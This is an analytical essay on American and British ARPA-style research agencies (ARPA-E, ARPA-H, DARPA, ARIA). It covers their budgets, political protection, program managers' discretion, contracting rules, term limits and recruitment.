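| Millions of dollars | ARPA-E | ARPA-H |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, enacted | 460 | 1,500 |
| Fiscal 2026, request | 200 | 945 |
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | 350 | 1,500 |
| Fiscal 2027, request | 200 | 945 |
| Fiscal 2027, House bill | 300 | 1,500 |

Congress gave ARPA-E $350 million for fiscal 2026, the amount the House had proposed, rather than the Senate's $414 million, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). This cut the agency's budget by 24 percent in one year and left it slightly below the $353 million it received in fiscal 2018, even before adjusting for inflation. Congress has kept the agency open but has let its budget shrink, and an agency that starts fewer programs is more likely to go years without a success.

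ARPA-E has still done better than research that carries a more obvious political label. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested nothing for the Department of Energy's research on wind, solar and hydrogen, which had received $480 million the year before, and the House committee agreed. ARPA-E can work on almost any energy technology, so its supporters can describe it in whatever terms suit the government of the day. DARPA has also changed its emphasis with new administrations, an ability Azoulay and colleagues call "amoeba-like." By law ARPA-E's aims include lower greenhouse gas emissions, but the department's 2027 request presents its programs as a contribution to "restoring U.S. energy dominance." The White House was evidently not persuaded, since it proposed its deep cut to ARPA-E in the same document.

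ARPA-H's budget has held up better. The House's health bill for fiscal 2026 would have cut it, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*, but the final law kept it at $1.5 billion. The Clinical Research Forum, an association of research institutions, reports that the House bill for 2027 proposes the same amount, $555 million more than the administration requested. So a civilian mission can apparently attract its own consensus. Cancer affects voters of both parties, and members of Congress have long supported medical research. But ARPA-H's early programs are only now old enough for their failures to become visible, so Congress has not yet had to show much patience.

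Neither agency has a final budget for 2027. A stopgap law holds spending at 2026 levels until December 11, 2026, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its health bill only on November 16, which left less than four weeks to reconcile it with the House version.

### The dismissal of ARPA-H's first director

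Money is only part of political protection. On February 14, 2025, the Trump administration fired Renee Wegrzyn, the first director of ARPA-H, whom President Biden had appointed in September 2022. She had more than a year left in the four-year term set by law. A spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services said that leadership often changes "to align with the incoming president's priorities," according to McKenzie's *ARPA-H Director Fired by Trump Administration* (2025). He did not mention any failed program or mismanagement.

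DARPA's directors also often leave when a new president takes office. Stefanie Tompkins, a Biden appointee, left in January 2025. Wegrzyn's dismissal is therefore weak evidence that health research has less protection than defense. But it shows that a fixed term in a statute may not protect a director whom the president can appoint without Senate confirmation and, in practice, remove at will.

The change was probably harder on ARPA-H than it would have been on DARPA. An acting director, Jason Roos, ran ARPA-H for eight months in 2025, when it was about three years old and had had only one permanent director. DARPA has had more than twenty directors and much longer to establish its habits. Alicia Jackson became director of ARPA-H on October 20, 2025. She had been a program manager at DARPA and then deputy director of its biology office, so the administration does not seem to have wanted to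 abandon the model.

Still, there are signs of political strain inside ARPA-H. Its data chief left in protest when the department canceled contracts for mRNA vaccines (Fierce Biotech, *ARPA-H data chief departs over disagreement with mRNA vaccine rollback*). A program manager who saw this might reasonably hesitate to propose an mRNA program, even if nobody had forbidden it, though it is unknown whether any manager has.

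### ARIA's legal protections

Britain tried to write political protection into law. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 allows ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. Ministers can dissolve the agency by regulation, but not until February 2032, ten years after the act became law. A government that wanted to close it sooner would need a new act of Parliament.

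This is more than Congress has given ARPA-E or ARPA-H, but the act does not guarantee ARIA a budget. The agency depends on government grants, so ministers who had lost patience could leave it legally intact with almost nothing to spend. One Parliament also cannot prevent a later one from repealing the act.

Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, under which most British public bodies must answer requests for their records. When the bill was in the House of Lords in 2021, Labour's front bench backed an amendment to bring ARIA under the Act, and Baroness Chapman called the government's determination to keep its decisions secret "worrying." Labour took office in 2024 and kept the exemption. In July 2025 Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had proposed the amendment, asked the science minister, Lord Vallance, whether the new government believed in transparency.

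Vallance, who had sat on ARIA's board before becoming a minister, replied that a small agency should spend its time on research. ARIA has to answer requests for environmental information under separate rules, and those requests alone had taken 300 hours in the previous few months, according to Hansard's *ARIA* (2025). He said that ARIA publishes its grant recipients, its operating costs and where its money goes by region, and that the National Audit Office examines its accounts every year. He also said the founders of the original ARPA believed that other countries had failed to copy it because they kept their agencies "on too short a leash."

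Clement-Jones answered this well by pointing out that DARPA itself is subject to the American freedom of information law. Vallance responded that DARPA is much larger. But 300 hours is about eight weeks of work for one person, which would be a nuisance for a small agency but wouldn't threaten its existence. British law already lets public bodies refuse requests when disclosure would harm commercial interests or frank internal discussion. Bodies outside central government can generally refuse any request that would take more than 18 hours to answer.

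A list of grants does not explain why a programme director chose one team over another, or why a project continued after missing its targets. ARIA gives its directors unusual freedom in these decisions, so outsiders have more reason to want the records. The best argument for secrecy is probably that staff write more honestly about a failing project if they do not expect to read their words in a newspaper. Vallance relied mainly on a weaker argument, the administrative burden.

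ARIA still faces political questions despite its legal protection. On September 8, 2026, its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. Fisher, who had spent seven years at DARPA, said the key difference between the agencies was that "Aria still has to prove its existence," according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). DARPA had done so over nearly seventy years. She told the peers that ARIA was "on track to deliver that same kind of success" on a fraction of the budget.

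The first statement is a frank description of ARIA's position, and the second is a forecast that nobody can check yet. A law can stop a minister from closing the agency before 2032, but ARIA's supporters have no earlier success to point to when someone complains about a failed program.

Much of the hearing dealt with subjects other than failure. Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of ARIA's "activation partners," the investors and other organizations it had chosen to help turn research into companies, were based in the United States. He feared they would buy the best British inventions and take the profits abroad. Fisher answered that the partners had agreed to set up in Britain and invest all the money there, and that a young company's survival mattered more than whether its investors were British.

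ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had resigned before the hearing. Critics had accused him of creating a conflict of interest by taking a senior job at the American AI company Anthropic. Fisher said ARIA had no role in that decision, and agreed that its chair should not have a conflict that impedes the agency. The case strengthens the argument for disclosure, because the public has an interest in knowing how an agency handles its leaders' outside commitments, and disclosing this would not make its research less ambitious.

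### Supporters who narrow an agency's freedom

An ARPA's supporters can also harm it. Russell uses the term "badvocacy" for heavy-handed influence by powerful supporters over an agency's budget, staff or choice of problems. ARPAs have few permanent staff, so they need legislators, senior officials, companies and customers to advocate for them, but those supporters usually have strong opinions about what the agency should fund. Russell wants champions who defend an ARPA without otherwise interfering.

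He had seen the problem himself when he took charge of ARPA-H in May 2022 with an uncertain budget and no authority to hire program managers. Legislators held strong and conflicting views about what the agency was for, and members of Congress from several states lobbied to host its headquarters. In Britain, the peers' questions about American investors are a milder example. Fisher also conceded that ARIA spends too much of its money in London, Oxford and Cambridge, and said it was changing how it hires. Spreading research money around the country is a reasonable goal for a government, but a programme director who has to consider it may pass over the best team.

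Supporters can also make an agency too cautious. Many of them want impressive technology within months, so an agency that fears for its budget may look for problems with a ready solution. The success rate in its annual report would then rise, and readers would probably think the agency was improving, even though it had become less likely to produce something like the internet.

Russell presents this as a prediction and suggests ways to test it. Researchers could count the unpopular decisions an ARPA is free to make and see whether freer agencies have more impact. They could also check whether an agency's champions defend its failures or only advertise its successes. Nobody has published such a test, and with so few ARPAs it would be hard to separate the effect of political interference from other differences among them. Mansfield's provision gives Russell some support, since Congress used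 it to narrow what ARPA could study. But Congress also interfered heavily with DARPA over Total Information Awareness, and many people would say it was right to, so that case is a problem for any simple rule that politicians should keep away.

A legislature can set limits on a research agency without choosing its projects. It can forbid domestic surveillance, or require that companies receiving public money invest in Britain, and still let program managers decide which battery or vaccine to pursue. Managers can plan around such rules if they know them in advance, but it is much harder to plan around a senator who wants a particular laboratory to win.

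Russell also wants agencies to estimate each project's risk in advance and to publish how many projects fail. If an agency expected 80 percent of its projects to fail and 78 percent did, it could argue that it was taking the risks Congress created it to take. He admits that such a record would invite criticism. ARPA-E, for example, would have had to publish its failures while the White House was asking Congress to close it.

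## Program managers' discretion and the trust it needs

Political protection gives an ARPA room to fail, and its program managers decide which risks to take. In the 1960s, a manager at ARPA had to convince only two people to fund a project, the office director and the head of the agency, as Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University recounts in *Cloning DARPA Successfully* (2009). ARPA-E works in much the same way. Only its director can approve an award, but *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) reports that, according to staff, the vast majority of decisions follow the program director's recommendation.

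The agency's director therefore has to trust one program manager with tens of millions of dollars. In the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), program directors said they wanted their boss to argue with them about technical details, and then to trust them when they recommended funding, redirecting or ending a project. Several said the worst thing that could happen to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. An agency director who doesn't understand the science can't have that argument, and may start to micromanage. Trust also breaks down if the program manager isn't good enough to spend the money without close supervision.

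Researchers, in turn, have to trust the manager with unpublished ideas. A manager designing a program asks a laboratory about its unfinished work and may visit a rival laboratory the next day. Azoulay and colleagues warn that if managers are careless with what they hear, the agency can lose its reputation and its supply of new ideas.

Researchers also need some confidence that the money will keep coming. In *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding*, by Piore, Colatat and Reynolds, professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said that DARPA could cut off their funding in the middle of a project. They believed that Tony Tether had ended contracts because of budget cuts unrelated to the research. Losing the money was especially hard on professors who were using it to pay doctoral students. Several of them afterwards took care not to depend too much on any one agency.

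The parent department has to trust the agency enough to leave it alone. The Department of Energy had a small division for novel, high-risk energy research from 1977 to 2000, but it was part of the department's ordinary structure and had to follow civil service rules. It never achieved "transformational" results, according to the National Academies. ARPA-E has more independence. The department's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) still described ARPA-E's program directors as having "significant autonomy," even though the administration was asking Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half.

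As of 2017, ARPA-E set aside the full cost of each project in the first year, often three years' worth of money, in case Congress gave it nothing the next year. DARPA was confident enough of its budget to pay for projects year by year. Setting the money aside protects ARPA-E's teams, but the National Academies thought the agency's small and uncertain budget left it little capacity for strategies lasting decades.

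### Managers who connect researchers

In Fuchs's account, DARPA's program managers change the direction of a field by getting researchers to work on common problems, and they use grants partly to bring those people together. The popular press often portrays DARPA as a venture capitalist that places risky bets for the military, which Fuchs thinks misses most of what its managers do.

Since 1968, DARPA has run a council of leading scientists and engineers to match military needs with new technologies. When Fuchs wrote, 20 to 30 of them met with about 20 program managers for nearly a month each July. They also visited bases and watched training exercises. For the rest of the year, the managers traveled between laboratories, looking for people whose work was heading in a similar direction.

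The manager then gives small amounts of money to several of these researchers, who may not know each other and may be working on competing solutions. DARPA requires them to present their work to one another at workshops. Over time they develop common ideas, and a new research community forms. The manager also tries to fund all the parts a new technology needs. In computing, these included materials, manufacturing tools, chip designs, software and system architecture. Eventually the military or private companies are supposed to take over.

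Some quantitative evidence supports this account. Azoulay and colleagues report Phech Colatat's finding that MIT researchers with DARPA money were more likely to form new collaborations than those with money from other agencies, though this may be because DARPA chooses people who like working with strangers. The workshops also depend on researchers trusting the manager, because they have to show unfinished work to people who may be competing with them for the next round of funding.

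Fuchs saw no reason why a civilian agency could not work this way. She expected the main difficulty in energy to be finding out what the country needed without a single customer to ask. She proposed two councils, one of scientists, like DARPA's, and one of people who knew the energy problem well. By 2017 ARPA-E had not adopted the intensive gatherings. The National Academies found only anecdotal evidence that it was building new research communities, although its program directors introduced researchers to possible partners. So ARPA-E had copied the manager's power to choose projects more fully than the work of connecting people, which was at least as important in Fuchs's account of DARPA.

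### DARPA compared with the National Science Foundation

Piore and colleagues interviewed 22 MIT professors and 12 current or former officials to find out how DARPA differs from the National Science Foundation (NSF). As expected, they found that DARPA's managers had a lot of discretion, but they were surprised by how much NSF's managers had.

An NSF program manager can fund a proposal that the review panel ranked below others. The manager needs a supervisor's approval, typically sought in a memo explaining the choice, and NSF trains new managers in the procedure. Some divisions discuss these cases as a group. But managers don't often overrule a panel, and when they do, they usually argue that the discipline needs the work. Most managers come from the discipline whose proposals they handle, and Piore and colleagues think they share its idea of good science. One manager responded to the complaint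 that NSF cares too much about feasibility by defending feasibility at length.

Many of the professors said that NSF required so much evidence of feasibility that they had to do much of the research before applying. Several applied for money for work already under way, then used it to start new work that became the basis of their next application. They found dealing with NSF dull, but valued its grants because the money was secure and there was little reporting. They were very enthusiastic about the intellectual side of working with DARPA, where they met people from other fields and thought of the managers as collaborators. Nearly all of them had received DARPA money, so the interviews leave out people who had tried to get it and failed, or had never wanted it.

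Piore and colleagues compare a DARPA manager to the host of a cocktail party, who invites the guests, introduces them and changes the subject when a conversation flags. NSF's managers look after existing communities, while DARPA's create new ones.

One professor who had served on NSF panels said that he and his colleagues could pick out risky, original research perfectly well if NSF told them to. If he was right, a government that wants bolder research could start by giving its reviewers different instructions, which would be much cheaper than founding an ARPA. But one professor's confidence in his colleagues is weak evidence, and new instructions would not create new communities of researchers.

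### How ARPA-E's program directors choose projects

Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's review scores to compare the projects the agency funded with those a conventional agency would probably have funded. Their analysis began as consulting work for the National Academies, and Kearney is an investor with a firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.

Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received for 33 programs between 2009 and 2015. They left out the agency's open calls, in which several program directors shared the decisions. Outside experts had scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Most proposals had two to four reviews. ARPA-E selected 31 percent of the proposals. Goldstein and Kearney also interviewed nine current and former ARPA-E staff members.

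To imitate ordinary peer review, they ranked each program's proposals by average score and drew a line so that the number above it matched the number the program had funded. BEEST, a program on batteries for electric cars, received 74 proposals and funded nine, so the line came after the ninth-highest score. They called a funded project "promoted" if it was below the line, because a strict ranking would have rejected it.

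Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent were promoted. Ranking proposals by their lowest score gave a share of 52 percent, and ranking them by their highest gave 47 percent. According to the National Academies, an earlier version of the analysis, which filled each program's budget from the top of the ranking, gave 49 percent for the agency as a whole. In that version, the share ranged from about 30 percent to 91 percent across programs.

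The share of promoted projects would have been zero if the program directors had always followed the ranking, and close to 69 percent, the rejection rate for full proposals, if they had ignored the scores completely. The actual share is much closer to 69 percent. An extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 points under a strict ranking.

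The line itself is uncertain, however. Reviewers' scores for the same proposal typically differed by about 0.7 points, so an average of three reviews has a standard error of roughly 0.4, which is large when most proposals' averages are within a point or so of each other. Different reviewers could easily have put other proposals above the line, and experts in general probably liked some of the promoted projects well enough. The figure of about half shows that the program directors did not follow the ranking, but it exaggerates how far they disagreed with expert opinion.

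Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to prefer those on which reviewers disagreed. They also favored proposals that at least one reviewer had scored highly, and a very low score from another reviewer did not seem to deter them. When Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, the preference for disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the preference for a high top score grew stronger. Directors also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score. This result is less reliable because Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, and reviewers used this one in only 2 percent of reviews.

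A program director may also have good reasons that no reviewer could see. Each reviewer reads only a few proposals, while the director reads all of them and wants a mixture of approaches. BEEST, for example, funded new battery materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that did not use lithium. The director may also know that a certain reviewer gives everyone low scores.

Promoted projects were about as likely as the others to produce a publication, a patent application or some sign of commercial interest, which is mildly reassuring about the directors' judgment. But the most important comparison is with the rejected proposals that had high scores, and nobody knows what those would have produced.

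### Changing and ending projects

ARPA-E program directors rate each of their active projects green, yellow or red every quarter. Green means the project is meeting its milestones, yellow means it has missed some but can recover, and red means it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. In the data the National Academies analyzed, 55 percent of the ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. A red project had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating in the next quarter.

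Active management mostly meant that directors renegotiated projects. On average, ARPA-E extended projects by half a year and added $0.2 million to awards that averaged $2.3 million. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any milestone change was probably higher, because the database did not record revisions to targets or due dates. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why, then often changed the target or the deadline. The director might also make later milestones harder if a team was meeting them easily.

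Terminations at ARPA-E were rare. The National Academies reported 25 among 440 completed projects, but elsewhere in the same chapter put the number of completed projects at 234, so the rate was between 6 and 11 percent. All but three of the terminated projects ended on a red rating. Some other projects were rated red for several quarters in a row and still ran to the end, because ARPA-E had no rule requiring termination after a certain number of red ratings.

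*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), a separate study of the agency's internal data, found that program directors responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or schedule they had cut produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This suggests that the directors were cutting weak projects, though a cut can also disrupt a good one. The ratings are also not fully independent, because the program director who rates a project has often chosen it too, and one who has already decided to end it has an incentive to mark it red.

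DARPA seems to renegotiate in a similar way. According to Piore and colleagues, its contracts typically set unrealistically high targets to start a discussion about the technology. When a team misses one, DARPA first asks whether the target was right. This probably leads to better research than rigid milestones would, but it gives the manager a lot of power over the team. If almost everyone misses the targets, DARPA can find grounds to end almost any contract, and the researchers have to trust the manager not to abuse that power.

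### The Heilmeier questions

The Heilmeier questions are the main formal check on a manager before a program starts. The manager has to explain in plain language what the program is trying to do, how people do it today, and what limits them. The manager also has to say what is new in the approach, why it should work, who cares, and what difference success would make. The remaining questions cover the risks, the cost, the time needed, and the "exams" that will show progress midway and success at the end.

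The questions make it harder for managers to get money for a subject just because it interests them. They also produce a written record that the director can use later. If a manager promised a battery at a certain cost within three years, everyone can see whether it happened. DARPA and ARPA-E ask applicants much the same questions, so the teams have to make similar commitments.

But the questions have little effect on which teams receive the money. The director also can't always check the answers, since the manager usually knows more about the subject, and a persuasive person can make a weak idea sound important. How much the answers restrict a manager also depends on who runs the agency. Heilmeier and Tether emphasized milestones and go/no-go reviews, while in the 1960s and 1990s DARPA relied more on finding the right people, according to Azoulay and colleagues. DARPA started the ARPANET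 before the questions existed and built its stealth demonstrator under Heilmeier, so its most famous successes don't show which approach is better.

Civilian agencies modeled on ARPA can also use the Heilmeier questions, since none of them is specific to military research, but "Who cares?" is harder to answer when an agency has no customer in its own department.

### Contracting law

A manager also needs a legal way to pay the chosen team. In the 1960s, ARPA's managers could fund unsolicited proposals and carry unspent money over to the next year.

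Congress narrowed this freedom with the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which requires full and open competition for most federal procurement contracts. For basic research, an agency can comply by publishing a general call and selecting proposals after peer or scientific review. DARPA does this through its broad agency announcements. A manager can no longer give a procurement contract to a favorite laboratory without a competition or a legal justification for skipping one. But government staff can do the review, and they don't have to rank the proposals against one another. DARPA's managers therefore kept most of their discretion, though they have to advertise for proposals and judge each one by published criteria.

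Other transaction authority widened the manager's options again, because the 1984 act's competition rules do not apply to these agreements. Congress still wants competition for prototypes where practicable. ARPA-E can also use other transactions under *42 U.S.C. § 16538*, the law that governs the agency, but it mostly uses cooperative agreements, a type of grant in which the agency stays closely involved. The National Academies reported in 2017 that a team typically had to pay 5 to 20 percent of a project's cost under a cooperative agreement, compared with 50 percent under an other transaction. A large company might accept the higher share in return for better terms on intellectual property, but few startups could afford it.

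Legal freedom also does little good if officials are afraid to use it. The MIT professors found that DARPA's contract auditors, whom it borrows from the military services, understood the research and helped them explain missed targets. DARPA looks for auditors who can use the contracting rules creatively. The Federation of American Scientists' *When Ambition Meets Reality* describes the opposite attitude at the Department of Energy, whose offices kept a standard "termination for convenience" clause in their clean-energy awards. The clause lets the government end an agreement even if the recipient has done nothing wrong. Office leaders knew they could have used a more flexible authority or asked for permission to drop the clause, and some staff strongly objected to it. The offices kept it mainly because they always had, and because following custom seemed the safest way to avoid trouble with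 Congress or the inspector general.

This caution turned out to be risky. In October 2025 the department announced that it was terminating 321 awards worth about $7.56 billion, largely in states and districts that Democrats represented, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *The High Cost of Retreat*. The department named ARPA-E among the affected offices. A team can prepare for a go/no-go milestone and can usually accept the result if the manager is fair, but it can't prepare for a decision by the parent department that is unrelated to its work. The manager who promised the money can't do much about such a decision either.

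### Favoritism, accountability and talent

Discretion makes favoritism easier to hide. Robert Taylor chose the ARPANET team partly for its "cultural fit." He may have been right, but a manager helping a friend could give the same reason. The risk comes with the job, because managers come from the research community they fund and usually return to it. ARPA-E assigns another program director when the usual one has a conflict of interest. This deals with clear cases, such as a former employer, but not with a preference for people who think like the manager. Peer review also has "old boy" networks, but a panel makes it harder for one person to steer money to a friend.

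Managers also face few consequences for poor choices. Program directors at ARPA-E often leave before anyone can tell whether their programs worked, and Azoulay and colleagues note that a program's failure does not necessarily affect its director's next job. A bad reputation among other researchers might, but researchers who hope for money from the same agency have a reason to keep quiet. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that a National Academies evaluation of ARPA-E, published in August 2026, recommended performance measures that reward risk-taking. Such measures would have to distinguish sensible risks that failed from careless ones, which only someone who knows the field well can do.

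Dependence on talent is the hardest of these problems to solve with rules. A weak program manager does limited damage under peer review, because the panel makes most of the choices. At an ARPA the same person could spoil a whole program, though a gifted manager can also do more good. An agency that can't recruit unusually good managers would probably be better off with peer review.

The case for accepting these dangers rests largely on peer review's bias against novelty, for which there is experimental evidence. In a randomized study by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, which the National Academies cite, evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise. But reviewers' scores also help predict a grant's results. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that among grants from the National Institutes of Health, a score one standard deviation worse was associated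 with 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact papers. Later work on the same data found that the scores predicted results only near the top of the ranking. People who overrule a score often think they know better, but they are sometimes wrong. In a study of hiring, employees whom managers had chosen despite low test scores left sooner than those who had scored higher.

One expert is also not necessarily less biased than three. ARPA-E's program directors often have the same kind of career as the reviewers they overrule. If they are more open to novelty, it is probably because the agency hires people who like risk and tells them to take it. An ARPA that gave its managers full discretion but criticized them for every failure would probably get cautious choices and less protection against favoritism than a panel provides.

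Agencies may be able to get some of the benefit without an all-powerful manager. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that they try "golden tickets," which let a single reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. ARPA-E's program directors already favor proposals with one enthusiastic supporter. A golden ticket doesn't let the reviewer assemble a team or revise a milestone, but using one requires no new agency or exceptional recruits.

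ARPAs could also have managers write a memorandum when they depart from a ranking, as NSF does. ARPA-E's program directors already have to justify their selections to the agency's leaders. A short written reason for each project moved up the ranking would take perhaps an hour, and would let a later evaluator check whether directors had overruled reviewers for technical or personal reasons. DARPA would find this harder because it has no panel ranking to show when a manager has departed from expert opinion.

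## Term limits, recruitment and turnover

Program managers keep this discretion for only a few years. DARPA (2016) called short tenure probably the most distinctive feature of its culture and the most important reason for its continuing inventiveness. The agency prints the expiration date prominently on each manager's ID badge.

A fixed departure date is supposed to create urgency, because a manager with four years can't spend two of them waiting for a perfect plan. Turnover also brings in people who know the latest research. Stefanie Tompkins, who then ran one of DARPA's technical offices and later the whole agency, said that people who stay in one place tend to become averse to risk and refine their work when they should start afresh. Managers also gain little from expanding their staff or making a program permanent, since someone else would soon take over. Turnover makes it routine to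 end projects, because a new manager has no loyalty to the teams a predecessor chose and can drop a weak one without admitting a mistake.

A fixed term also limits the damage from bad hiring. Tompkins estimated that 30 percent of new managers turned out to be "amazing," but said nobody could tell in advance which ones. An agency can take a chance on an unusual candidate if a disappointing one will leave in a few years without a dispute, but it also loses its best managers when their terms end.

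DARPA also sees an advantage in forgetting, because employees with long memories may cite an old failure as proof that something is impossible, even after new tools have made it possible. Its example is stealth, which became practical in the 1970s thanks to new radar-absorbing materials and computers that could keep an unstable aircraft flying. But an engineer who knew exactly why earlier attempts had failed would have been well placed to notice that the obstacles were gone, so the example seems to support keeping better records at least as much as forgetting.

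### The arithmetic of a three-year term

Suppose an ARPA-E program director spends the first 18 months of a 36-month contract designing a program. If publishing a call, reading the proposals and negotiating the awards takes another six months, three-year projects would start in month 24 and end in month 60. The agency's average extension of half a year would move the end to month 66. The director would be there for only the first 12 of the projects' 42 months.

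Designing the program faster helps, but a three-year project fits into a three-year term only if it starts on the director's first day. ARPA-H has the same problem with longer programs. According to its *Program Manager Application*, programs last up to five years, and the agency expects each manager to launch a new one every 12 to 18 months. Managers serve three-year terms, renewable up to a total of six years.

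The table allows six months for choosing teams at ARPA-E and assumes that an ARPA-H manager starts programs at the fastest of these rates. It leaves out project extensions.

| Program | Work starts | Work ends | Manager leaves | Time without the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E, three-year projects, 18-month design | Month 24 | Month 60 | Month 36 | 24 months |
| ARPA-E, three-year projects, 6-month design | Month 12 | Month 48 | Month 36 | 12 months |
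| ARPA-H, first five-year program, no renewal | Month 12 | Month 72 | Month 36 | 36 months |
| ARPA-H, first five-year program, full renewal | Month 12 | Month 72 | Month 72 | None |
| ARPA-H, second five-year program, full renewal | Month 24 | Month 84 | Month 72 | 12 months |

A manager who wants to see a program through generally needs a renewal, which the agency has to decide on before the program has produced much. A renewal after three years lets an agency keep its best people, but the agency has to identify them from the quality of their ideas and the first few quarterly reports.

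Even a manager who stays until the projects end will probably leave before the results are known. Matt Hepburn, a DARPA program manager in biotechnology, said that getting a technology into use might take five or ten years, so a manager's next employer has to judge the program by its early reputation.

The deadline may also encourage managers to start too many programs. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023, said in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that managers begin thinking about the next program as soon as they have sold one, because they have only four to six years. He said one of his own mistakes was taking on too much. With about eight programs and fourteen technologies in transition, he said, things start "falling through the cracks."

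### Handing over a program

ARPA-H plans for handovers between program managers. The agency's *What is a Program Manager?* tells candidates that managers customarily pass programs to their successors because terms and programs don't fully overlap. An ARPA-H recruiting flyer (2026) presents this as an attraction, promising managers that they can build initiatives that outlast their time there.

Companies that had been through a change of manager at DARPA were less enthusiastic. Richardson and colleagues found that a common complaint in the Technology Reinvestment Project was that "the new guy" cared more about his own new program than about getting the old one into use. Some of the DARPA managers they interviewed raised the same concern. In 1999 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, also warned that a program's objectives tend to shift when its manager changes.

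DARPA describes much the same behavior as a strength, because new managers with "fresh eyes" feel free to change or cut what they inherit. Both descriptions are probably accurate. A successor saves money by cutting a hopeless project, but wastes what DARPA has already spent by neglecting a promising one out of boredom. Someone would have to follow the abandoned projects to find out which happens more often, and DARPA's records are poor.

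SPEAKeasy, a military radio program of the 1990s, shows how much can depend on the original manager still being there. The radio used software to do the work of several separate radios, and it exceeded expectations in an Army exercise in April 1996. Six months later a new DARPA director decided to take the agency out of the field and withdrew the program's last 30 months of funding. The Army said it had no money to continue, and the Air Force wanted a finished product. SPEAKeasy might have ended in 1996 if the program manager had not happened to mention it to a Pentagon official at a retirement ceremony. The official set up a working group, which led to a joint radio program for all the services, and the Navy was soon buying radios based on the technology. The joint program later ran into serious trouble, and in 2011 the Pentagon canceled its main radio for ground vehicles.

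Timing makes these losses more likely. In the 1970s DARPA developed a laser-guided seeker for an Army rocket, but the Army decided not to pay for the guided version. At about the same time, the Army was looking for a more accurate artillery shell, and engineers strengthened the seeker to survive being fired from a gun. It went into the Copperhead shell, which the Army bought in large numbers. This reuse depended on somebody knowing about the seeker at the second opportunity. Richardson and colleagues found that DARPA had few effective ways to keep promoting a technology after a program ended, particularly once its manager had left.

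They recommended matching a new manager's term to the expected length of the projects, which would solve much of the problem. They also wanted better training, more efficient handovers, and incentives for newcomers to treat inherited programs as their own. An agency could create such an incentive by counting inherited programs when it decides whether to renew a manager's term. The term limit also limits training, however, because the tailored training that the Pentagon defended to GAO has to fit the managers' short tenure.

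### Why people take the job

A DARPA manager often gives up a tenured post or a good job in industry for lower pay and no job security. Many do it because they have had an idea for years without the money to pursue it. Some of the managers DARPA interviewed called themselves "bored academics," and many spoke of serving their country. Quite a few had previously done DARPA-funded work and wanted to give something back.

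Prestige matters a lot in recruitment. Elliott was about to take leave from the University of Chicago to run a startup when a DARPA manager, whom he had met once, called to ask if he would interview. He had been obsessed with DARPA since he was 12, so he needed little persuading.

The job can also lead to a better one. Azoulay and colleagues name several former managers with prominent later careers, including Robert Taylor, who founded the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, and Pradeep Khosla, chancellor of the University of California, San Diego. These are some of the most successful former managers, so their careers are a poor guide to what an ordinary manager can expect, but an ambitious scientist may still see them as a reason to take the job.

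University researchers can return to their old jobs more easily than people from companies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a professor work for a federal agency while remaining a university employee, whereas someone from a biotechnology company normally has to resign. About 16 DARPA managers, a little over a tenth, came under the act in 1991, and the number had doubled by 2001. ARPA-H offers the same arrangement to people from universities and certain other nonprofit organizations. But the law limits an assignment to two years, with an extension of up to two more, so a professor on leave will often have to return before a program ends.

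The job has other drawbacks. ARPA-H requires a full-time commitment, and professors have to negotiate what happens to their labs at their home universities. Managers can't write papers with the teams in their programs. After leaving, they may start a company, but they may never represent it to the government on a specific contract or similar matter they handled at the agency. These rules prevent some of the favoritism that managers' discretion makes possible, but also make the job less attractive to people who hope to profit from what they learn.

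The researcher Benjamin Reinhardt, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why and how does DARPA work?*, argues that a good DARPA manager would also make a good hedge fund analyst or first employee at a startup. An ARPA that can't match those salaries has to find people who want something else, such as the chance to start a new field.

### What a new agency can offer

A new agency is unproven and has no famous alumni, so candidates can't know whether three years there will help their careers, even if a legislature gives it money, freedom and special hiring rules on its first day.

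ARPA-H has strong legal powers to recruit. GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2024) reports that the director can appoint scientists outside the civil service rules and set base pay as high as the President's salary, $400,000 a year. ARPA-H bases managers' pay on what they earned before, so in principle many don't have to take the pay cut that DARPA's managers describe.

ARPA-H was slow to recruit. In Report on Research Compliance (2022), an official expected the agency to hire 30 to 40 program managers. By July 2024 it had 15 among its 66 scientific staff. Part of the delay was deliberate, because ARPA-H waited for its first director and then hired administrators before most of its scientists. Candidates also spend two to three months presenting and defending their program ideas in interviews, which must put off some people who have another offer.

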